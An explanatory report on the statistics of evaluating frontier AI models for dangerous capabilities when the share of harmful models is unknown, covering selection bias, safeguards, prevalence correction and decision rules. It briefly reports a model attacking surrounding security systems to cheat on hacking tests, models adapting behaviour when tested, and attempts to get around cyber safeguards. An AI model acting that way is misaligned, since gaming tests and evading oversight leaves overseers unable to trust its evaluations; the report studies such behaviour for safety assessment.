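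The bias is reversed for AI models because people see outcomes only for the models that pass. In the 100-model example, apparent sensitivity is 0% and apparent specificity is 100%.

The usual correction estimates the harmful share separately for each result and weights it by how common that result is:

sensitivity = P(flag) × P(harmful | flag) / [P(flag) × P(harmful | flag) + P(pass) × P(harmful | pass)]

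With the true figures, this is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80. In medicine, the correction works if the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same test result. In the example, multiplying the negative group by ten gives the right answer.

A developer that withholds every flagged model cannot estimate P(harmful | flag), however much data it has on released models. The outcomes are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 0, if none of the 17 flagged models is harmful, to 17/19, or 89%, if all of them are.

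The remedy is to investigate some of the flagged models much more thoroughly, without releasing them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates with the same proportions, so that 170 are flagged, and experts spend months on a random 17 of these in a secure setting. If they find that 8 are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of flagged models runs from about 23% to 72%. With 20 harmful models known to have passed, the sensitivity would be between about 66% and 86%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 0% to 89%.

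OpenAI's early test results for Astra suggested that it had a dangerous capability, and several more weeks of testing confirmed this. The later tests could not show how much harm Astra would have caused if released without safeguards.

### Range restriction in hiring

Employers see the job performance only of the people they hire. If they hired on test scores, nearly all of their employees have high scores, and the correlation between scores and performance is weaker among employees than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. The standard correction is

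corrected validity = rU/√(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score and varies by the same amount at every score.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, give an example in which an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of that among all applicants, so U, the ratio of the larger to the smaller, is 1.67. Correcting for this would raise an observed validity of .30 to .46.

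For a developer that releases the safest-scoring 83% of its models, U is only about 1.27, and a true validity of .50 would appear as .41. This small reduction applies to an outcome that varies smoothly across all models, but serious harm is concentrated among the models with the most dangerous scores, which the developer withholds. If the evaluation reports only "flagged" or "passed", every released model has the same result, so there is no correlation to correct.

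Researchers can also correct too much. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had often taken a value of U from studies where employers hired on the test itself and applied it to studies where they hadn't. Many validity studies give a new test to existing employees, whom the firm hired by another method, such as an interview. Hiring on the interview narrows the range of scores on the new test only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores are correlated.

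The difference can be large. Suppose an employer hires half of its applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlate at .50 with a new ability test. The standard deviation of ability scores falls only to about 92% of its original value, so U is 1.09. The same observed validity of .30 should rise to about .32, not .46.

Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above .50 between common hiring methods, so they expect most corrections in this situation to be below 10%. They concluded that psychologists had overestimated the average validity of many hiring methods by .10 to .20, and acknowledged that they had used and taught the faulty approaches themselves. Most of the methods that had ranked high still ranked high, and structured interviews now ranked first.

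To correct an estimate of an AI evaluation's validity for the absence of withheld models, researchers would need to know how developers chose which models to release. Suppose developers withheld the worst 17% of models on an older test, and researchers then run a new biology test on the released models. U, the standard deviation of new-test scores among all models divided by that among released models, is about 1.05 if the two tests correlate at .50. It is about 1.19 if they correlate at .88, which is plausible given how much AI benchmarks overlap. When a government request or a manager's judgement decided the release, any correction is a guess because nobody knows how strongly the new test correlates with the basis for that decision.

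### Safeguards can hide a correct warning

Releasing flagged models with safeguards makes their outcomes visible, but a successful safeguard prevents the harm that would have shown the flag to be right.

Suppose the developer releases all 100 models and puts strict safeguards on the 17 flagged ones, eight of which would cause serious harm without protection. If the safeguards prevent serious harm in half of these eight cases, four of the 17 models (24%) still cause it. If the safeguards work in 95% of cases, the expected number falls to 0.4 (2.4%). That is the same share as among the 83 models that passed, so the evaluation appears to carry no information, because the safeguards prevented most of the harm that would have shown the flags were correct.

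To avoid this mistake, researchers need to know what a model can do without its safeguards and what users can get from it with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report both. A model that lacks a dangerous capability may be safe even if it rarely refuses. If a model has the capability but refuses reliably, it may be safe to offer through the developer's servers, but publishing its weights would let people remove the safeguards.

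Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' safety reports and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but did not report how the protected versions performed. OpenAI compared protected and unprotected versions in its report on o1. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to protected models.

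Even good figures for both versions leave some uncertainty. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This suggests that Astra's training blocks far more misuse, but OpenAI also uses other layers of protection, and attackers keep finding new methods. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat the result of testing a protected model as only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

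### Recording the decision before and after the result

A developer can measure an evaluation's effect on its decisions without waiting to see whether the model causes harm. Before anyone sees the results, the people responsible for the release decision write down what they would do with the model, under what conditions, and how likely they think the model is to cause harm. After reading the results, they record their new decision and the reason for any change. Someone outside the launch team keeps the first record so that nobody can revise it later.

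The decisions worth investigating are the ones the evaluation changed. Suppose the developer in the 100-model example had intended to release every model but withholds 17 because of the evaluation. With a loss ratio of 100, withholding the eight harmful models avoids a loss of 800 and withholding the nine safe ones causes a loss of 9, for a net gain of 791. If only one of the 17 were harmful, the net gain would still be 84. Researchers could therefore show that the evaluation had helped by confirming that at least one of the 17 is harmful.

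If the developer had intended to withhold all 100 models, following the evaluation would lead it to release 83. Later outcomes are much more useful in this case, because people can observe the models whose treatment changed. Those outcomes would show that following the evaluation made things worse, because the two harmful releases did more harm than the 81 safe ones did good. Outcomes can show whether it was right to release a model that the developer would otherwise have withheld, but not whether it was right to withhold one that the developer would otherwise have released.

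The GPT-5.6 preview comes close to having such a record, although a government request changed the plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was starting with a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". Outsiders therefore know the original plan and the reason for the change, and can estimate the delay at about two weeks. No comparable statement exists for Astra.

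Staff might misstate the release plan they record before the evaluation, for example by writing down a reckless plan so that the evaluation looks influential, or a cautious one so that they look responsible. They may also have seen early scores during training, in which case the plan already reflects some of the evaluation's effect. Outsiders could check the record against a written policy, but existing policies are too vague for this. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would be well suited to keeping the record.

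### Testing released models again

Researchers can also run a new evaluation on older models whose outcomes are already known. In the 100-model example, they would test the 83 released models and see whether the new evaluation flags the two that caused harm. The old evaluation missed both, so the result directly measures what the new one adds. With only two such models, however, the estimate is imprecise. Even if the new evaluation flags both, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to such models runs from about 16% to 100%.

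Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a simple retrospective test. It ran the same task on eight other models, which took little time, and found that the result did not distinguish Fable 5 from them. Evaluators could routinely run this check before treating a finding as a reason to restrict a new model, because a test that also flags many models already in public use without serious harm probably has low specificity.

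Developers can also use a known incident to test safeguards. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards its public products had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It then built a new test from the incident, in which models get very hard hacking tasks and tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

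Such tests are vulnerable to hindsight. Evaluators who know how an incident happened can easily design a test that would have caught it, but this is weak evidence that the test would catch the next one. It would be fairer to fix the test and its pass mark first, then apply them to incidents the designers had not studied.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users, watches what happens and then decides whether to widen access. This produces some outcome data for models that the developer would otherwise withhold. GPT-5.6 went first to 20 partners, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to a larger group of defenders.

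These early groups are small and trustworthy, so a first stage without serious incidents is weak evidence that a public release would be safe. If none of 20 partners causes a serious incident, the share of such partners who would cause one could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The result provides almost no information about members of the public who intend harm.

To learn about the evaluation as well as the model, a developer would have to put flagged and unflagged models through the same early stages with the same safeguards, and compare how often each group produced warning signs, such as attempted misuse or unauthorised actions by the model. The people classifying these events should not know which models the evaluation had flagged. Warning signs are far more common than disasters, so they allow much larger samples. For example, in a simulation of more than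 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that rarely misbehaves on coding tasks might still be very helpful to an attacker, so researchers would need to show that a warning sign predicts the harm they are concerned about.

Staged release can also reveal the downsides of caution, which are easier to observe than prevented disasters. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A developer can run a new safeguard on ordinary requests without letting it block any, record which ones it would have blocked, and have reviewers check how many of those were harmless.

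All of these designs need someone to keep recording what happens after launch. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier AI systems require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs. If investigators trace only half of all serious incidents to the model involved, the two harmful releases in the example will, on average, be counted as one, and the observed harmful share will fall from 2.4% to 1.2% even though no model has become safer.

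## What goes wrong when nobody knows how many models are harmful?

The value of an evaluation depends heavily on the base rate. With a loss ratio of 100, the running example's evaluation is worth following if 1% of candidates are harmful but not if 5% are. No developer knows which figure is closer to the truth, and records of past releases can't settle it because they leave out the models that developers withheld.

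### Unmeasured, changing or undefined

The base rate may be a definite number that nobody has measured. Suppose a regulator has a long list of existing models and a settled definition of harm. Experts could investigate a random sample of the models in a secure setting and count the harmful ones, but this would be slow. They would have to investigate 69 models and find them all safe before the 95% upper limit on the base rate fell below 4.3%, where the useful range ends.

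The base rate may also change as models become more capable. If 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of models are harmful in four successive generations, the average is 3.75%, which is within the range where the evaluation is useful. A developer that relied on this average would follow the evaluation, but at 8% it should withhold every model. Measuring the earlier generations more precisely wouldn't correct the mistake.

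Finally, the base rate may have no definite value, because whether a model is harmful depends on how the developer releases it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, might well count as harmful without the protections OpenAI added, but OpenAI judged it fit to release with them. Similarly, Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold once the required safeguards were in place.

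Whether a model is harmful also depends on its users and on society's defences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools it has and what other systems it works with. A model that is good at exploiting one kind of software flaw may be harmful this year and safe next year, after most companies have fixed the flaw. Stating the conditions of release, the users and the date defines the base rate of harmful models, though that rate still has to be measured.

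Changing the definition also changes the evaluation's accuracy. Suppose new safeguards make five of the ten harmful models in the table of 100 safe, and the evaluation had flagged four of those five. It still flags the same 17 models, but 13 of them are now safe, so its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Similarly, Singh (2013) warns that people often treat the sensitivity and specificity of tools for predicting violence as fixed, when both can vary with how common violence is in the group.

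### Why counting flags isn't enough

An evaluator could try to estimate the base rate from the share of models that the evaluation flags. Some flagged models are harmful and others are false alarms, so

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

where p is the base rate. The evaluator observes the left side, but the right side has three unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe the same difficulty with a single imperfect medical test: the data provide one piece of information, and the model has three parameters.

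Very different situations can therefore produce the same count. Each row of this table describes 100 invented models, 17 of them flagged:

| Harmful models | Harmful models flagged | Safe models flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Value of the evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0 |

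The last column uses a loss ratio of 100 and counts the loss from withholding one safe model as 1. In the first row, the developer should release the models that pass. In the other two rows, it should withhold every model.

Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. Testing 10,000 models instead of 100 would measure the flagged share more precisely but wouldn't show which row was true. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that adapt their behaviour to the test. More results from the same kind of test don't solve the problem there either, because the model's behaviour limits what the test can reveal.

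An evaluator who knows something about the test's accuracy can still use the number of flags to estimate how many models are harmful. If sensitivity is 0.80, at most about 21% of the models can be harmful, because a higher base rate would produce more than 17 flags even without any false alarms.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the equation has only one unknown. Rogan and Gladen solved for it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

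To derive their correction, first collect the terms that contain p:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Then subtract the false-positive rate from both sides and divide:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the false-positive rate. The denominator is the share of harmful models that the evaluation flags minus the false-positive rate. If the evaluation flags harmful and safe models equally often, the denominator is zero and the flags provide no information about the base rate. For the 100 models in the running example, the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70, which is the correct 10%.

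Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's sensitivity (0.941) and specificity (0.969), as measured in an earlier study, lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because the earlier study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

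AI researchers have begun to use the same formula for individual outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when one language model grades another's answers. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones would give 60% to a model that is right half the time. Researchers can measure a grader's errors by asking people to check a few hundred more answers. But to measure a dangerous-capability test's errors this way, evaluators would need a few hundred more frontier models whose danger is already known, which they can't easily find.

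The formula can give impossible results even for outputs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether the titles that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one set of films, the estimate of the judge's specificity was based on three titles, and the formula made three of the four corrected rates negative.

Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable accuracy figures perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula. A test's accuracy must be the same on the cases researchers want to count as on the cases they used to measure it. If evaluators measured specificity on easy cases, such as old, weak models, the formula would count some false alarms among new models as harmful models.

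### Two flags in twenty models

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models and flags two. The sensitivity is 0.80, but the specificity is uncertain. The next table gives the base rate that the formula implies for four possible values of the specificity. Each interval shows the uncertainty from testing only 20 models, if the sensitivity and specificity are exact. The loss ratio is again 100.

| Specificity | Implied base rate | 95% interval | Best policy at the implied base rate | Value of the evaluation |
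| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% to 31% | Release everything | 0 |
| 0.92 | 2.8% | 0% to 33% | Follow the evaluation | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 6.7% | 0% to 36% | Withhold everything | 0 |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 1.5% to 40% | Withhold everything | 0 |

In the running example, the evaluation is useful when the base rate is between 0.12% and 4.3%. Higher specificity changes this range only slightly, at the upper end. The evaluation has no value at an implied base rate of 0%, which is below the range, or at 6.7% or 12.5%, which are above it. The developer should release every model in the first case and withhold every model in the other two. The estimated value is positive in a narrow band between these cases, where specificity is about 0.901 to 0.933.

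Evaluators can't realistically measure specificity that finely. If an evaluation passed 92 of 100 models known to be safe, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would run from about 0.85 to 0.96. Evaluators would need roughly 1,100 safe models to measure specificity to within ±0.016, about the width of the band.

Even if the evaluator knew that the specificity was exactly 0.90, 20 models would be far too few to estimate the base rate. Two flags in 20 are only about 1.5 times as likely if 1% of models are harmful as if 10% are. An evaluator who initially considered these two base rates equally likely should end up about 60% confident in the lower one. An evaluator would need to test about 1,000 models to have an 80% chance of telling a base rate of 5% from one of 1%.

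Small samples often produce negative estimates too. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. For example, if an evaluation with a specificity of 0.90 flags only one model in 20, the implied base rate is −7%. When 1% of models are harmful, a sample of 20 has about a 35% chance of producing one flag or none, either of which makes the estimate negative. If evaluators replace a negative estimate with zero, they shouldn't treat that zero as evidence that no models are harmful.

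The interval from Rogan and Gladen's original paper is also unreliable in such cases. It assumes that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* attributes its poor performance to this assumption. With a specificity of 0.95, the interval would run from about −11% to 24%. The table's intervals instead come from exact limits on the flagged share, with negative values replaced by zero.

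Finding no flags can be even more misleading if the evaluation is weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge meant to catch faults in conversations with customer-transaction agents. The judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is uninformative about how common the faults are. If an evaluation with a sensitivity of 0.20 flagged none of 20 AI models, the 95% upper limit on the base rate would be about 70%. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the limit would be about 17%.

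### Estimating accuracy from mixed groups

Evaluators normally measure accuracy on models they already know are harmful or safe. If they can't be sure about any single model, they may still know roughly how many models in each of two groups are harmful. Mixed group validation uses this knowledge to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The psychologists Dawes and Meehl proposed it in 1966, and others have since used it to study tests for faked symptoms, where researchers rarely learn for sure who was faking.

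Suppose that 80% of the models in one group are harmful and that the evaluation flags 66% of them. In a second group, 10% are harmful and it flags 17%. If the evaluation is equally accurate in both groups, the flagged share rises in a straight line with the base rate. The slope is

(0.66 − 0.17)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.70

Extending the line down to a base rate of 0% gives the false-positive rate, 0.17 − 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.10. Extending it up to 100% gives the sensitivity, 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80. Both rates match the running example, and nobody had to identify any harmful models to calculate them.

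*Mixed group validation* (Frederick, 2000) applied the method of that name to a memory test that 723 criminal defendants had taken before trial. It estimated a higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate than earlier studies that had to classify each person. Frederick argued that relatively weak information about groups could be enough to check a better test.

But the result depends heavily on the assumed base rates. If evaluators wrongly assume that the second group contains no harmful models, they will treat every flag in it as a false alarm and estimate a false-positive rate of 17%. The next table keeps the first group's base rate at 80% and changes only the assumption about the second:

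| Assumed base rate in the second group | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.99 |

All four rows fit the flagged shares perfectly, so nobody can tell from the data which assumption is right. Using the estimates in the Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't help, because for the second group the formula returns the base rate that the evaluators assumed.

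The mistake also carries over to other models. Suppose the evaluation flags 19% of a third group. The true base rate in that group is about 13%, so the developer should withhold every model. But a developer using the figures in the first row of the table would estimate a base rate of about 3% and release the models that pass.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) discussed psychologists who judge the risk of suicide from telephone calls. They seldom learn what happened to the callers, so the base rates are unknown, and Goldberg wrote that this rules out mixed-group analysis. AI developers are in much the same position, although they could use the method if experts had thoroughly investigated a random sample from each group.

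The method also assumes that the evaluation is equally accurate in both groups, but a group with many harmful models may contain more extreme ones, which are easier to catch. If the sensitivity were 0.80 in the first group but only 0.40 in the second, the evaluation would flag 13% of the second group. The method would then estimate a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.95, making the evaluation look better than it is in either group. These figures would not reveal the error. *A Description of Mixed Group Validation* finds that researchers may be able to detect violated assumptions only when the violation is severe.

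Small groups also make the estimated sensitivity imprecise. With 20 models in each group, its standard error is about 0.14, compared with about 0.09 if evaluators tested 20 models known to be harmful. If the two groups had base rates of 20% and 10%, the standard error would be above 1, making the estimate worthless. Jewsbury and Bowden (2014), in *A Description of Mixed Group Validation*, conclude that the method always has a wider margin of error than testing known cases. It works best when one group is almost entirely harmful and the other almost entirely safe, but evaluators have the least need for it in that case.

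*A Bayesian approach to mixed group validation of performance validity tests* (Mossman, Miller and colleagues, 2015) reports that typical uses of mixed group validation can produce vague, biased or impossible results. The Bayesian version replaces each fixed base rate with a range of plausible values. Doing the same for AI models would reflect the uncertainty better, but with so few models, the answer would still depend mostly on the range that evaluators chose.

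Adding more tests can in theory remove the need to know any base rate. Lewis and Torgerson explain that three independent tests of the same group can produce eight patterns of results. Since the total is fixed, counting how often each pattern occurs gives seven independent numbers, which is enough to estimate seven unknowns: the base rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Two tests also suffice if researchers give both to two groups with different base rates.

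The tests have to be independent among harmful models and among safe ones. Allowing each pair of tests to share errors adds two unknowns per pair, one for harmful models and one for safe ones. With three tests, that makes 13 unknowns to estimate from only seven counts. AI benchmarks overlap so much that independence would be hard to defend. With 20 models, many of the eight possible patterns of test results would also probably never occur.

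### Which models to count

Even a developer that knew the outcome for every past model would have to decide which models to compare a new one with. Statisticians call this group the reference class. In this invented example, different choices lead to opposite decisions:

| Reference class | Harmful models | Estimated base rate | Best policy in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 2 of 200 | 1% | Follow the evaluation |
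| Recent frontier models | 2 of 20 | 10% | Withhold everything |
| The developer's own line | 0 of 5 | 0% | Release everything |

Counting all models gives the most data, but much of it is about small models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Adding 1,800 more of them would lower the estimated base rate of harmful models from 1% to 0.1% without making the next frontier model any safer. It would probably also make the evaluation's specificity look better.

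The developer's own earlier models may have the most in common with the new model, including its training methods and safeguards. But five safe models are compatible with a base rate of harmful models as high as about 45%, or higher if the five are versions of one another.

Recent frontier models seem the best starting point for assessing a new one, because they are closer to it in capability than the full list of models and more numerous than one developer's models. But there are still few of them, and the group keeps changing, so the same 20 models may no longer be a good comparison six months later.

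The choice of reference class affects accuracy as well as the base rate. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* describes how researchers estimate a medical test's accuracy from a sample they consider representative of a particular reference class. Lewis and Torgerson add that a test may be practically perfect in one population but not in another. So a developer shouldn't combine a base rate for frontier models with a specificity measured on all models. It should also choose the reference class before seeing the new model's results, so that it can't pick whichever class supports the decision it prefers.

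### What a safe record shows about the next model

Suppose a developer has released 15 models in a row without serious harm. If each model were a random draw from a fixed pool, this would be encouraging. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the pool, gives the next model a 1/(n + 2) chance of being harmful after n safe ones. After 15, that chance is 1/17, or about 5.9%.

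Developers don't draw models from a fixed pool, because they try to make each one more capable than the last. Suppose instead that models become harmful once they reach some unknown level of capability, which is equally likely to be any of the next 20 steps. If each model is one step more capable than the last, the chance that the next one reaches the dangerous level is 1/(20 − n) after n safe models:

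| Safe models so far | Chance that the next is harmful, fixed pool | Chance that the next is harmful, rising capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 10% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 20% |

The same record of safe models lowers the estimate in one case and raises it in the other. It raises the estimate when capability is rising, because each safe model rules out one level at which danger might have begun, making it more likely to begin at the next.

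This example assumes that the dangerous level is certain to be within 20 steps. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should start with a 2.5% estimate that the first model is dangerous. After 15 safe models, they should be more confident that there is no dangerous level within the 20 steps, but should still raise their estimate for the next model to 4%.

Until Astra, OpenAI had rated no model Critical for cybersecurity, so an estimate of the rate of Critical models based on its past ratings would have been zero. That estimate would have been very poor evidence about Astra, because OpenAI had not previously tested a model with Astra's capabilities.

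### How earlier models can still help

Earlier models provide some evidence about a new one. A count of Critical models leaves out that OpenAI's models had already reached High. Someone who followed those ratings would have had good reason to expect a Critical model eventually, without knowing which model it would be. OpenAI also published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels, so that it could track their progress and plan its response.

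If progress is gradual, the size of the step from the previous model matters more than the number of safe models before it. In the example with 20 steps, the first full step has a 5% chance of reaching the dangerous level, which is above the useful range. A model a fifth of a step more capable than a safe predecessor would have a 1% chance, and the evaluation would be very valuable. A model two steps more capable would have a 10% chance, and passing the evaluation would not justify releasing it.

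Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids some definitional problems. If both have the same safeguards and the same users, and society's defences haven't changed much, a developer can focus on what the new model can do that the old one couldn't. Similarly, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

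The weakness of this argument is that capability can rise smoothly on average while a particular dangerous skill appears suddenly, as with Claude Mythos Preview's success on the 32-step simulated attack. The success rate on a long attack can jump even if models improve steadily at each step. If a model has an independent 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it completes them all about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so about 52% of the time.

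Evaluators can reduce the risk of surprise by measuring success at each step of a task as well as on the whole task. They can also test versions of a model during training, so that less changes between tests. Evidence from earlier models is a fairly good guide to a minor update with unchanged safeguards, but a weak guide to a much larger model or one with new tools.

Earlier models are unlikely to give a developer an exact base rate, but they may support a range. If that range were 0.2% to 4%, it would lie entirely within the running example's useful range, and the developer could follow the evaluation without knowing the exact rate. If it were 0.2% to 10%, the best policy would still depend on the true base rate.

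## How can an evaluation be judged while the base rate stays unknown?

A developer that doesn't know the base rate still has to decide whether an evaluation is worth running and what to do with the result. It can work out the base rates at which the evaluation would help, cap the share of harmful models that the evaluation may miss, choose the policy with the smallest regret, or ask experts to estimate the risk. These approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains that when the best action depends on an unknown fact, there are reasonable ways to choose but no single best one.

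### Reporting the useful range

With a loss ratio of 100, the evaluation in the running example is useful at base rates from 0.12% to 4.3%. Evaluators can publish this range and ask decision-makers whether they think the true base rate lies inside it. The range depends only on the evaluation's accuracy and the loss ratio, so evaluators don't have to estimate how many models are harmful. Two decision-makers who put the base rate at 0.5% and 3% can also agree to use the evaluation. A single figure for its value would hide this agreement, because it would differ for each of them.

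Decision-makers can also estimate the base rate as a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator could put the chance of an inaccurate answer between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%, to show their uncertainty. If the decision-makers' whole range for the base rate lies inside the range where the evaluation is useful, the developer should follow the evaluation.

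But relying on the most likely base rate can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose an official thinks the base rate is probably 1% but sees a 10% chance that it is 50%. Each policy's expected loss is linear in the base rate, so an official who wants the lowest expected loss should use the probability-weighted average of the two figures, which is 5.9%. That is above the useful range, so the official should withhold every model. Even a 7% chance of the higher figure would lead to the same decision. Evaluators should therefore ask about unlikely but high base rates as well as the best guess.

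Doctors can also be unsure how likely a disease is before they test for it. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* considers a doctor who can treat a patient, not treat them, or test first, when there are two possible figures for the probability of disease. A doctor who dislikes not knowing which figure is right would give the less favourable one extra weight.

The main weakness of reporting a range is that it may not settle the decision. A decision-maker who puts the base rate between 0.2% and 10% still doesn't know what to do, and one with no estimate has nothing to compare with the range. The useful range is also only as reliable as the accuracy figures used to calculate it.

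### Capping the share of harmful models missed

A developer who doesn't know the base rate can require the evaluation to miss no more than, say, 5% of harmful models, and then flag as few safe models as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) recommends it for diagnosing cancer, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy could be fatal, while the opposite mistake causes anxiety and extra medical bills.

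The approach doesn't need a base rate because it counts missed models as a share of harmful models and false alarms as a share of safe ones. It doesn't need a loss ratio either. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts it with methods that minimise total loss, which require a loss for each type of error and don't guarantee a limit on the worse error. A cap on that error is also easy to put into a safety framework and explain to the public.

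The next table shows what different caps would mean for the running example if harmful and safe models' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the developer can move the pass mark. The last column uses a loss ratio of 100.

| Maximum share of harmful models missed | Share of safe models flagged | Useful range of base rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 0.12% to 4.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.22% to 7.4% |
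| 5% | 32% | 0.33% to 12% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.58% to 30% |

Strictly capping one error rate can leave the other high, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates with data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The paper proposes letting a classifier return no verdict on some cases and limiting both error rates among the rest. In the running example, a developer could hold both error rates to 5% among models that get a verdict by leaving about 36% of models without one. The developer could then test those models more thoroughly.

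Even if the evaluation meets the cap, the developer doesn't know how many harmful models it will release. With a 5% cap and 1,000 candidates, the developer would release an average of 0.5 harmful models if the base rate were 1%, 5 if it were 10%, and 25 if it were 50%. In the last case, 6.8% of the released models would be harmful.

The cap also requires a trustworthy estimate of sensitivity. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that ad hoc adjustments to ordinary classifiers don't reliably keep the error below the limit. Suppose evaluators test 100 positive controls and set the pass mark so that exactly five of them pass. The evaluation would still have about a 62% chance of missing more than 5% of such models in future. To be 95% confident of meeting the cap, the evaluators could let at most one of the 100 pass.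 With fewer than 59 positive controls, they couldn't reach that confidence even by flagging every one. Finding 59 suitable controls would be very difficult.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) raises a more basic objection to fixed error rates. Medical trials conventionally limit one kind of error to 5% and the other to 10–20%, but statistical theory doesn't justify these figures, and they ignore how much harm each error does. Similarly, a 5% cap on the share of dangerous models that an evaluation misses is the same whether those models would cause moderate damage or a pandemic.

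A developer justifying a 5% cap over a 1% cap would still have to consider the loss ratio and the base rate. If the loss ratio is 100 and only 0.2% of models are harmful, following the evaluation with a 5% cap causes a larger expected loss than releasing every model. A cap is therefore most useful when a regulator has already decided, for other reasons, what share of harmful models an evaluation may miss.

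### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the loss from a chosen policy minus the loss from the best available policy, given the true base rate. Under the minimax-regret rule, a decision-maker calculates each policy's largest regret across all the base rates considered possible, then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Manski recommends this rule for decision-makers who can't defend any particular set of probabilities.

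The developer needs to check only the lowest and highest base rates, because each policy's largest regret is always at one end of the range. The next table uses the losses already calculated for the running example, counting the loss from withholding one safe model as 1:

| Policy | Regret if the base rate is 0.1% | Regret if it is 5% | Regret if it is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always release | 0 | 4.05 | 49.5 |
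| Always withhold | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the evaluation | 0.02 | 0.15 | 9.55 |

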